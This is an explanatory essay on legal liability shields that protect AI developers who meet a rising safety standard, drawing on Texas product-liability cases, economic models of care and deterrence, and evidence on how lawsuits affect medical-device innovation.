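# Liability shields for AI developers who meet a rising safety standard

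## What is a performance-conditioned liability shield?

A performance-conditioned liability shield is a legal rule that protects a product's maker, such as the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, from some or all lawsuits over harm the product causes, provided the product meets a measured level of safety. The required level could be a maximum error rate or a minimum score on a safety test, and a public authority would raise it as the technology improves. Developers get more certainty about what they may owe, and in return the public is supposed to get safer systems sooner. People injured by a qualifying system lose some or all of their claim against its developer, so they may not be fully compensated unless the rule provides another source of payment.

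Any such rule has to settle how much legal protection an official approval should give after an injury, and two lawsuits in Texas raise that question. They concern TruDi, a navigation system that shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the device company Acclarent announced in 2021 that TruDi would use machine learning. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery with TruDi in June 2022, and Donna Fernihough did in May 2023. Both suffered strokes, allegedly after damage to a carotid artery, and both say the AI contributed. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received eight reports of malfunction or injury in the roughly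 three years before the AI was added and at least 100 afterward, but such reports are unconfirmed and cannot establish a cause.

The FDA had let TruDi onto the market. An FDA recall record lists it under the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Reuters found that most AI-enabled devices don't have to be tested on patients before they are sold, and that their makers often point to older devices that contained no AI. A court could give such a clearance very different weights. If a device has passed the FDA's fuller review, called premarket approval, federal law can block state lawsuits altogether, which is known as preemption. A 510(k) clearance has no such effect, and BioWorld reported in August 2023 that the trial judge in one case against the device maker Bard did not let the jury hear about the clearance.

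Texas law falls between those extremes. Under the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, a court presumes that a manufacturer or seller is not liable for a product's design if a federal agency approved the product "after full consideration of the product's risks and benefits". It is debatable whether that wording covers a device cleared because it resembles an older one.

### What an injured person ordinarily has to prove

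Claims like these belong to tort law. The US Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes "legally cognizable harm to persons or property", meaning harm for which a court will give a remedy.

Negligence is the default form of liability. The injured person, the claimant, must show that the defendant failed to act as a reasonable person would and that this failure caused the harm. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) applies one test of reasonableness to AI. Under that test, the defendant acted unreasonably if the missing precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause however careful they were. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026)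 gives the example of a tiger's owner, who is liable for any injury it causes, whatever steps the owner took to contain it.

Product liability is a special regime for commercial sellers. The claimant generally has to prove that the defendant sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The Congressional Research Service notes that the claimant generally does not have to prove the seller was negligent. Liability is strict for a manufacturing defect, such as a bad part in a single unit. But if the defect is in the design of every unit, the claimant usually has to show that the maker could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence.

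Herbosch points out that most harmful AI outputs come from training rather than a faulty component, so courts will tend to treat them as design defects. He would treat bad training data as equivalent to a manufacturing defect and apply strict liability. The Texas presumption covers design defects but expressly excludes manufacturing defects, so a certificate that protects a developer under the usual classification could fail to protect it under Herbosch's.

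Proving a claim is also expensive, and the defendant holds most of the evidence. Bishop, in *AI Litigation Update*, describes a patient who asked a Texas court, before filing any suit, to order Acclarent to testify about who had supplied the AI in its device and why the company had included it. She declined Acclarent's offer of a written statement naming the supplier. The trial judge ordered the testimony in April 2024, but an appeal court sided with the company in June because she had not shown that her need for the testimony outweighed the burden of providing it. The rule about who must prove what may decide a case when one side has so little information.

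### The ladder of protection

Shields differ mainly in how they change that burden and in how much money the claimant can recover. The table lists them from strongest to weakest. "The ordinary claim" means whatever negligence or product liability law would require without a shield.

| Form of shield | What the developer must prove | What the claimant must prove | What the claimant can recover from the developer |
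|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity | That the product and the harm fall within the protected class | No proof of carelessness helps, unless the statute makes an exception | Nothing |
| Affirmative defence | Every fact the defence rests on, such as a passing test result | The ordinary claim | Full damages, but only if the defence fails |
| Rebuttable presumption | That it met the standard | A fact that overturns the presumption, and then the ordinary claim | Full damages, if both proofs succeed |
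| Cap on damages | That it met the standard | The ordinary claim | Damages up to a ceiling |
| Bar on punitive damages | That it met the standard | The ordinary claim | Full compensation, but no extra sum meant as punishment |
| Certificate as evidence | Nothing; it may show the certificate to the jury | The ordinary claim | Full damages |

Immunity and an affirmative defence can both end a claim completely, but immunity often allows a judge to dismiss the case before the parties exchange evidence. A developer that relies on an affirmative defence has to prove the facts that support it, which gives the claimant a chance to examine the test records and argue that the result was wrong.

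The rebuttable presumption is harder to classify, as *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, a decision of the Supreme Court of Texas, shows. Milburn was riding in a 2011 Honda minivan when a pickup truck hit it. She had fastened her seat's detachable belt in a way that left her lap unbelted, and the crash made her quadriplegic. At trial her side presented studies in which 50 of 53 people made a mistake fastening the same belt. The jury found that Honda had complied with the federal safety standard, which raised the Texas presumption, but also that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, which rebutted it. The jury put Milburn's damages at about $37 million, and the trial court ordered Honda to pay just under $26 million.

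The Supreme Court of Texas reversed, and Honda owed nothing. The majority reasoned that evidence of a defective design does not by itself show that the federal standard permitting the design is inadequate, because otherwise the presumption would serve no purpose. If Milburn had shown that the standard was inadequate, Honda's compliance would have become "just another piece of evidence" on the ordinary claim. Justice Devine objected in dissent that nobody could meet the majority's requirements, which in effect made conclusive a presumption that the legislature had called rebuttable. His worry has some force. One can tell little from a shield's label without knowing what a claimant must show to overcome it. Kansas also has a presumption for products that meet government standards, but a claimant there can rebut it by proving that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional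 precautions, which is much easier to prove.

For the same reason, the order of the ladder is only approximate. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) records that many states have limited what injured people can recover since the 1980s, and a tight limit can protect a defendant more than a presumption that claimants easily overturn. A hypothetical cap of $1 million would have left Milburn with less than 3 percent of the loss the jury found. A bar on punitive damages, by contrast, does not reduce compensation and matters only where the conduct was bad enough for a court to consider punishment.

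In the weakest form of protection, a certificate is evidence for the jury to weigh. Under federal vehicle law, for example, meeting a safety standard does not exempt a manufacturer from common-law liability, though manufacturers often present their compliance as evidence of a sound design. Honda needed a Texas statute to get stronger protection.

### Four choices that define a shield

Whatever level of protection a legislature chooses, it also has to decide what the developer must achieve to qualify, which harms and claimants the shield covers, how long protection lasts, and who pays the injured.

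A shield should block claims only for the kinds of harm that the safety standard tests. In an earlier Texas case, *Kia Motors Corp. v. Ruiz*, a car had passed the federal crash test for air bags, but the plaintiffs claimed that faulty wiring had stopped the air bag from deploying. The test assumed deployment and did not measure how often it failed, so the court refused the presumption. Similarly, a model's reliable refusal to help with weapons is no evidence that its medical advice is accurate, so passing a test of one should not block claims about the other. Whose claims the shield blocks is a separate choice. A business customer can negotiate over risk in its contract, while a bystander has not agreed to any terms. Milburn, for example, was a passenger in an Uber, and the warnings in the owner's manual were written for someone else.

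The duration of a shield is harder to set for software, which can change after it is sold. Texas tests compliance against the standards in force when the manufacturer made the product, a rule that is simple to apply to a minivan. But TruDi's maker added AI about three years after the product went on sale. Even if the old version had earned a shield, that would be little evidence that the new one deserved it. A statute therefore has to specify which updates require a new test. It can also end protection early for misconduct. In Texas, a manufacturer loses the presumption if it withheld or misrepresented relevant information, before or after marketing the product.

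Texas made no special provision for compensating injured people. The jury had assigned 63 percent of the responsibility to Honda, 32 percent to the Uber driver and 5 percent to Milburn. Once Honda was out of the case, Milburn had only her settlements with the other defendants. This type of shield moves the loss onto the injured person, her insurers, or whoever else can be sued, which for an AI system would often be the hospital or business that used it. Alternatives include compulsory insurance and a compensation fund financed by developers or taxpayers.

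### Measured results and a rising bar

A performance condition requires the product to achieve a measured result. Part of the federal standard in Milburn's case sets such a condition by limiting the "forces and accelerations measured on anthropomorphic dummies in test crashes". Other parts specify equipment, and one of these, a clause permitting detachable belts, protected Honda. The case is therefore good evidence about how a presumption works in court but weaker evidence about shields that depend on test results.

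Conditions of procedure and disclosure differ from performance conditions because a company could meet all of them and still release a system that often fails. A procedural condition might require a developer to keep logs, restrict what its system can access and have a human supervise it. Federal cybersecurity agencies already urge companies that use AI agents to do all three, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026). A disclosure condition might require the developer to publish a safety plan. A measured performance standard can also allow frequent failures if it is set too low. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80 percent accuracy for some of TruDi's new technology. If that is true, a shield based on that goal would have protected a product that was wrong one time in five.

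A rising standard, unlike a fixed one, requires more of later products than of earlier ones. Federal seat-belt rules are an example. They allowed a lap belt alone in the rear middle seat of most cars built from September 1996, but required a shoulder belt as well, with narrow exceptions, in cars built from September 2007. Older cars remained compliant when the rule changed. Developers replace AI models far faster than manufacturers replace car designs, so an eleven-year interval would be too long to be useful for AI. A legislature would also have to decide whether a higher standard applies to models already in service.

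The term "safe harbour" causes some confusion because people use it for two kinds of protection. One shields developers from liability, and the other protects outside researchers from legal action when they test an AI system for flaws in good faith. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration collected views on both for *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024). A number of commenters wanted protection for researchers, and some doubted that developers should have any for harm their systems cause. The two protections can coexist, and researchers who can test freely might well expose a developer whose certificate is undeserved.

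### Who answers for AI at the end of 2026

Lawsuits over AI in the United States rely on general law, mostly state law. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to proceed, treating its language model as a product and not a service, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* recounts. The ruling came at an early stage and did not decide whether the product was defective. The European Union has gone further by statute with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats AI software as a product under strict liability. Member states must write it into national law by December 2026, according to K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026).

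Liability is least settled for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods or operating other software with little supervision. The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But existing law does not clearly make them liable. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found few precedents on who pays for a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be, partly because the developer and the user both shape what an agent does. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to attribute to software. The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could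 do things that would be crimes for a human, with nobody liable.

Since January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still contest causation and foreseeability, Baker McKenzie notes, and argue that others were at fault, so the statute does not divide responsibility between developer and user. Herbosch would base the division on the user's knowledge, so that a doctor who relies on a tool while fully aware of its error rate would bear part of the blame, but a user who could not have understood the risk would not. Srinivasan (2026) doubts that a simple chain of developer, deployer and user describes current practice, in which agents from several companies may work on one task.

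A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. How the law assigns liability affects what a shield could accomplish, because a developer will spend money to meet a safety standard only if avoiding the liability is worth more than the effort. If courts place most of the responsibility on users, a shield would give developers little protection they don't already have, but under strict liability it could become very valuable.

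## How does the threat of damages affect safety, and what does a shield remove?

Economists usually treat safety as something a company buys. Spending on testing, training or monitoring makes an accident less likely, and a company that expects to pay for accidents keeps spending until another dollar on safety would save it less than a dollar in damages. A liability shield spares the company some of those damages, so its effect on safety depends on how much care the threat of paying them was producing.

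*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) gave this idea its standard form. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that would do harm *h*. The expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the spending on care plus the expected harm. A company that always pays for all the harm it causes bears this whole cost, so the level of care that is cheapest for the company is also best for society.

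In the following invented example, a developer can choose among five levels of care before releasing a system. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 72 |

Level 2 has the lowest total. Moving from level 1 to level 2 costs 15 and prevents 25 in harm, while moving to level 3 costs another 20 and prevents only 10. A fully liable developer bears the total in the last column, so it chooses level 2. If a legislature grants the developer unconditional immunity, the developer bears only the cost of care and chooses level 0. Expected harm then rises from 25 to 100, and the injured bear all of it.

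A liability shield creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurance does too, but an insurer has good reason to inspect its policyholders, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm on balance when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. An unconditional shield passes the risk to strangers who can do none of this. Under a conditional shield, the safety standard has to discourage carelessness in place of an insurer's inspections.

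### Why damages deter too little

Few companies expect to pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell accounts for two reasons, limited assets and the chance that nobody sues. A company with assets of *y* and a probability *q* of being sued after an accident minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. For example, if a company with $2 billion in assets might cause $10 billion in harm, and injured people would sue only half the time, it will take the care appropriate to a harm of $1 billion.

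Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages. According to Trout, studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that such companies take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help. Trout also concluded that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover, but that many startups could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors' willingness to put in more money. These finances date from mid-2025, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $2 billion, and are a poor guide to fast-growing companies today. The $20 billion figure is also not an estimate of how much harm AI could do. Weil argues in the magazine *Noema* that ordinary damages cannot deter AI catastrophes too large to insure.

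Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, thinks other pressures, including the race for market share, distort developers' decisions at least as much. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. That is a guess about two people. But if the race leaves developers little attention for possible damages, a shield from those damages will not persuade them to do much for safety either.

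Even a rich company escapes liability for harm that nobody traces to it, or that is spread too thinly for any one person to have reason to sue. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that frontier developers disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for others to establish liability when harm occurs. The Texas patient who could not make Acclarent testify before she sued had a small version of this problem. Liability may even make the problem worse. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that it may discourage developers from investigating risks. A document showing that a company knew of a danger and did nothing is useful to a claimant. A shield that requires measurement would give developers a reason to investigate them.

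Courts are another source of error. In a negligence case, the court settles the required standard of care only after the accident. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1990) models what happens if the company cannot predict that standard. In the model, extra care saves the company money by reducing both the expected harm and the chance that a court will find the company careless. If the standard is fairly predictable, a little extra care greatly reduces that chance, and companies take more care than is worthwhile. If the standard is very unpredictable, extra care hardly changes the chance, and they take too little. The paper's example of a technology with great legal uncertainty was genetic engineering. AI agents seem a good candidate now, because there are few precedents for them.

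### Adding a standard while keeping liability

If damages deter too little, a government can require a minimum level of care. But the regulator usually knows less than the company. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell how much harm each company might do, so it has to set the same standard for all of them. The best uniform standard suits a company of average risk, so it makes safer companies spend too much and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

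Using a safety standard and liability together avoids much of this. Each company then takes the care the standard requires or the care liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater. The regulator can set the standard lower than it would without liability, because the threat of damages still pushes the more dangerous companies above the minimum. The lower standard spares the safer companies some expense. Shavell found that the combination is best unless liability is complete, in which case no standard is needed, or so weak that it pushes nobody above the minimum.

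Kolstad and colleagues reached a similar result from a different starting point. A minimum standard raises care, which helps if legal uncertainty was causing companies to take too little and hurts if they were already taking too much. When it helps, the best minimum is generally below the socially best level of care, because liability leads companies to take the remaining care. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Ewerhart and Schmitz, 1998) later completed the argument by adding a mild premise.

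This advice does not apply to a shield. Under full liability, a compulsory minimum at level 1 in the example does no harm, because the developer still chooses level 2. A shield with its bar at level 1 removes liability once the developer reaches that level, leaving no incentive to go higher. A full shield therefore needs a higher bar than an ordinary regulation.

### What a voluntary shield can buy

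Now suppose the developer gets full immunity if it reaches the bar, but may decline the offer and remain liable. If it declined, it would choose level 2 and expect to pay 50, with 25 for care and 25 in damages. It therefore accepts any bar that costs less than 50 to reach.

In a more realistic case, injured people recover only half their losses. The developer expects to pay 50 at level 0, 35 at level 1 and 37.5 at level 2. It chooses level 1, where the cost to society is 60, although level 2 would cost society less. It now accepts only bars that cost less than 35 to meet.

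| Safety bar | Cost of reaching it | Result if injured people would recover everything | Result if they would recover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10 | Accepts; care falls from 2 to 1 | Accepts; care stays at 1 |
| Level 2 | 25 | Accepts; care stays at 2 | Accepts; care rises from 1 to 2 |
| Level 3 | 45 | Accepts; care rises from 2 to 3, which costs more than it saves | Declines; care stays at 1 |
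| Level 4 | 60 | Declines; care stays at 2 | Declines; care stays at 1 |

A voluntary shield can lead a developer to meet the standard only if the extra care required costs no more than the damages the developer would otherwise expect to pay. Those damages happen to be 25 for both the fully liable and the half-liable developer. The fully liable developer will therefore spend up to 25 more than the cost of level 2. The half-liable developer will spend only up to 25 more than the cost of level 1, which is not enough to reach level 3.

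A voluntary shield does not make up for very weak liability. In the example, a bar at level 2 increases care only if injured people would otherwise recover between 30 and 60 percent of their losses. Above 60 percent, liability alone already leads the developer to level 2. Below 30 percent, the developer expects to pay so little in damages that avoiding them is not worth the 25 it costs to reach level 2. The percentages depend on invented figures, but any voluntary shield whose bar costs money to reach has a lower limit of this kind. The shield is therefore least useful for harms that are rarely traced or too large for the developer to pay for, where extra care may be needed most.

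The developer can also receive the shield's entire gain. When injured people would recover half their losses, the bar at level 2 lowers the total cost to society from 60 to 50, and the developer's costs fall by the same amount, from 35 to 25. Injured people as a group still bear a net loss of 25, because the harm they suffer falls from 50 to 25 but they lose the 25 they would have recovered. A law that required level 2 and left liability alone would produce the same care and reduce their uncompensated loss to 12.5. On these figures a legislature would choose the shield only if it could not pass or enforce the requirement, or if the lower cost to developers brought some further benefit, such as earlier release of a useful product.

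### What a single safety score hides

So far the example has one developer, one kind of harm, a fixed amount of use and a constant cost of care. Each of these assumptions makes a shield look better than it is.

A shielded developer gains nothing in court by exceeding the standard. Suppose that a new technique cuts the cost of level 3 from 45 to 30, which makes level 3 the best choice for society, with a total cost of 45. A fully liable developer would move to level 3 on its own. For a developer that already has immunity at level 2, the move would only add to its costs, so the authority has to raise the standard. It can now do so even where injured people recover only half their losses, because 30 is less than the 35 that the developer would expect to pay without a shield. If the authority had raised the standard before the technique existed, the developer would have left the scheme and gone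 back to level 1. A rising standard therefore has to follow the cost of safety quite closely.

The same standard can also be too low for some developers. If a second system would do three times as much harm at every level of care, level 3 would be best for it, with a total cost of 90, and full liability would lead its developer to choose that level. Immunity at level 2 would lead the developer to choose level 2 instead, raising the total cost to 100. With a compulsory minimum at level 2 and liability still in force, the developer would stay at level 3. Shavell's problem of the uniform standard returns because immunity removes the damages that corrected for it.

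A shield is likely to weaken precautions more against risks that the test does not measure. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) explained in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that if an employer rewards only the tasks it can measure, workers shift effort away from the others. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may neglect pupils' curiosity. Suppose a developer could spend 5 to prevent 12 in harm of a kind outside the test. Full liability would make the precaution worthwhile, but a developer whose immunity covered that harm would skip it. Limiting the shield to the harms tested, as the court did in the Texas air-bag case, preserves the incentive to take such precautions. It does not fully solve the problem if the developer has a limited number of engineers and assigns them according to what the test measures.

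A developer may also be able to influence the evidence. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI system that acts as a doctor, and the best legal rule in the model depends on what the medical record can prove. If the record separates the system's errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease, holding the AI liable for its errors works well. With poorer records, the best rule might be a safe harbour, strict liability or no liability. But developers design the logs, warnings and follow-up instructions that make up much of this record, and can do so with future lawsuits in mind. A certificate that ends a claim would give them a stronger reason to shape test results in the same way.

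Finally, total harm depends on how much people use a product as well as on how safe each use is. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes the level of activity from care in this way. A driver, for example, can reduce harm by driving fewer miles or by driving more cautiously. At level 2, a fully liable developer has to cover the remaining 25 in expected harm through its prices, but a shielded developer can charge less and sell more. If use doubled, expected harm would rise from 25 to 50, the same as when the half-liable developer was at level 1 without a shield. Wider use also has benefits, which could exceed the added harm, but the shielded developer has no financial reason to check whether they do.

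### What recent models of AI add

In the simple example, a developer with immunity spends nothing on safety. This probably exaggerates the danger, because customers may be willing to pay for a safer product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines this possibility in a model of one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses. The provider is not liable for accidents and suffers no direct damage to its reputation. The businesses bear the losses, for example when a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice.

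The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses can add safety training of their own before they compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as total safety training data grows, with diminishing returns. The provider's data helps every business but is less suited to each one's needs than that business's own data. A safer model is worth more to the businesses, so the provider can recover part of its spending through higher fees.

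The provider recovers only part of the gain, because bargaining leaves some of it with the businesses. Tsoy found that the provider may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry, even though the businesses would collectively be willing to pay for more. The businesses generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, since a safer product gives each an advantage over its rivals. The results are similar in an extension of the model that makes the provider liable.

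A shield's effect on safety therefore depends on whom it covers. Immunity for the developer alone might reduce safety less than the example suggests, provided that its business customers still pay for accidents and so will pay higher fees for safer systems. If the shield covered those customers as well, accidents would cost them less and they would pay less for safety, although they might still worry about their reputations. This mechanism can do little for bystanders. Trout's review of the economic literature found that market forces support liability mainly where the injured person is a customer, and that liability matters more for harm to third parties. A legislature that wanted to limit the damage to incentives could let business customers waive their claims and leave bystanders' claims intact.

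Tsoy also found that a compulsory safety minimum above what companies would choose leads to more investment, while a very strict one can make the provider leave the market or businesses stop using AI. A minimum for finished products below the level that companies already reach has no effect. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) disagree on this last point in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They model a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its system, and prove that a weak minimum imposed on the specialist can make the final product less safe than with no rule. The developer can do less because the rule obliges the specialist to make up some of the difference. In their model, this cannot happen once the specialist's minimum is at least as high as the safety level the market would have reached without a rule.

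Tsoy attributes the disagreement to the earlier model's simpler cost function and its lack of competition and bargaining between the businesses and the provider. Neither model has been tested against the behaviour of real AI companies, so the backfiring effect is only a possibility to guard against. Both models also concern compulsory rules, and a voluntary shield with a low bar is riskier than either model implies because it also removes damages. Tsoy's results assume that enforcement is perfect, that the businesses are similar, and that AI does not help any of them drive its rivals out of the market. The main measure of welfare does not directly count harm to consumers, and the model covers ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not catastrophes.

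In other models, more liability is not always better, even without a shield. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies a bank and an attacker who both use AI to search for flaws in the bank's software. If the bank gets access to the AI first, it can repair flaws before attacks begin, and greater liability makes it work harder at this. But an attacker who expects the repairs will hurry, so the extra defence can cost more than the harm it prevents. Partial liability can then be best, though full liability is best if the bank has a long enough head start. These results apply when the bank's software has few flaws to begin with, and they concern the liability of the AI's user, not its developer.

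Extreme harm is the hardest case for liability. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua analyse partly autonomous products, such as self-driving vehicles, that can cause both ordinary accidents and harm too large for full liability to be practical. For ordinary accidents, a well-designed liability rule can lead companies to make efficient choices about autonomy and research, sometimes by making them pay more than the harm they caused. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua find that liability cannot produce efficient choices about research aimed specifically at extreme risk, and that regulating that risk directly can work better. Immunity for catastrophes might remove little deterrence, since developers already expect to pay only a fraction of the harm, but for the same reason it would give them little incentive to meet the safety standard.

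## Does the fear of lawsuits keep useful products off the market?

A shield can bring useful products into use sooner only if liability is delaying them. In theory, liability could slow innovation, because the prospect of damages makes a new product more expensive to sell, or encourage it, because that prospect also makes a safer design more valuable to the company that invents it. Economists have found both effects, mostly in medicine.

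Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore published the first large study in 1993. They compared what large American companies spent on liability insurance in the 1980s with their research intensity, meaning research and development spending relative to sales. Companies with higher liability costs generally did more research. At the average level of those costs, liability raised research intensity by 15 percent. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if companies were responding to lawsuits over defective designs. At very high liability costs, liability reduced research intensity.

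The study compared different companies and had no control group unaffected by a change in liability. Inventive companies may simply attract more lawsuits. Viscusi acknowledges in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that cause and effect are hard to separate, and reports that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales.

Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later got a similar result from changes in state law. Their 2019 paper, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, recounts that medical-device patenting fell significantly in states that had reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits, compared with states that had not. A likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits want devices that make injuries less likely, so protecting doctors from suits reduces demand for such devices.

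### How lawsuits over jaw implants stopped work on other implants

The 2019 paper is mainly about a case in which liability did great damage to innovation. Vitek was the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints. Its implants began to break up inside patients, and the company went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants and had far more money. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant had contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants.

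DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced lawsuits over silicone breast implants, did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared product liability suits. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers needed many of the same materials, so they lost suppliers because of products that other companies had made.

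Galasso and Luo treated this as a natural experiment. They sorted medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into about 2,700 narrow technical classes, then compared the classes that consisted mostly of implants with the rest. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those products might have reduced research anyway. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. After that, the average implant class produced 0.98 patents a year, 36 percent fewer than the 1.54 that the earlier pattern predicted. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by roughly half relative to other high-risk devices, although that estimate is less precise.

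Other evidence suggests that the missing materials caused most of the decline, rather than a general distrust of implants. Foreign implant makers sold to the same American patients but could more easily buy materials from foreign suppliers, and patenting by American companies fell relative to theirs. Hospital records showed no significant drop in implant procedures. Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but this estimate does not fully count the injuries patients avoided because fewer faulty implants reached the market.

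### Why a supplier leaves when a manufacturer might stay

A simple model in the same paper explains why suppliers gave up the whole market instead of raising their prices. Each unit sold to implant makers brings the supplier an expected legal cost of *l*, and at a price of *p*, a share 1 − *p* of the makers will buy. The supplier maximises its profit, (*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*), by charging (1 + *l*)/2, and at that price a share (1 − *l*)/2 of the makers buy. With no legal risk, it charges 0.5 and half of them buy. If *l* is 0.5, it charges 0.75 and a quarter buy. Once *l* reaches 1, the supplier leaves because no maker will pay more than 1.

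A supplier loses little by leaving the implant market, because it still sells the same material to other industries. Consistent with this, Galasso and Luo found no fall in polymer patenting, even at DuPont. The supplier also knows little about how each customer uses its material, so it cannot easily charge careless implant makers more than careful ones, and its withdrawal hurts both.

A manufacturer has more to lose by leaving the market, and it can redesign the product. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) examined mass lawsuits against device makers themselves, following 45 leading companies from 1995 to 2020. It compared each company's new products in a category during litigation with those in other years, and used categories without litigation to account for general trends. While litigation was active, which was about seven years on average, a defendant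 was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA for a new device in the disputed category. Rivals also became less likely to apply in that category, though the drop was smaller.

The effect did not spread to other categories, and introductions of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended. Patenting did not slow. Judging by reports of deaths and injuries, devices introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones. These lawsuits discouraged new products much less than lawsuits did in the implant market, but manufacturers do sometimes leave a market, as several vaccine makers did in the 1980s.

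Seven years is also a long time to wait for a safer device. The rules of evidence may cause part of the delay, because a claimant can sometimes use a redesign to argue that the original was defective. Lawyers therefore advise companies to be careful about changing a product during litigation. States differ on whether courts may hear evidence of a redesign. Excluding it would remove one reason for delay without taking away anyone's right to sue.

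### What the 1998 law did

Congress responded to the shortage of implant materials with a narrow shield, the *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*. A supplier of materials or parts is not liable for harm from an implant unless it also made or sold the implant, or what it supplied caused the harm by failing to meet agreed or published specifications. The supplier can ask a court to dismiss the case before the claimant gets general access to its records. The manufacturer remains liable. After a claimant wins against the manufacturer, the court can bring the supplier back into the case if it finds that the supplier's negligence helped cause the harm and that the claimant is unlikely to collect the full damages from the manufacturer.

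Early dismissal was probably the most valuable part of the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. Clinton (1998) noted in *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998* that suppliers had never been found liable but feared that defending themselves would cost far more than they could earn from implants. A cap on damages would have done little for them because it would not have lowered their legal fees.

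The Act worked slowly. Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply after about a year. Patenting by American implant companies took four to five years to return to its earlier level relative to patenting for other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence suggestive, because device makers had also been looking for other materials and promising to cover their suppliers' legal costs. Patenting did not rise above its earlier level afterward, so the inventions missing from the 1990s were probably lost rather than postponed.

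The recovery is some evidence for liability shields, but weak evidence for shielding AI developers. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where the same problem could arise, because a few large suppliers may serve many small companies that could go bankrupt. A developer that earned little from medical customers might well forbid medical use of its model to avoid lawsuits. But DuPont could do little to make a jaw implant safer, while the developer of a language model largely determines how a medical chatbot built on it behaves. Exempting that developer from lawsuits would remove a threat that could improve the product.

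### Is liability slowing AI now?

Fear of lawsuits did not stop the leading AI developers from releasing new models throughout 2026, although courts had begun to hear product liability claims over chatbots. That fear may still have kept them from offering specialised products, such as medical or legal advisers, but this is hard to confirm because products that companies never announce leave little evidence.

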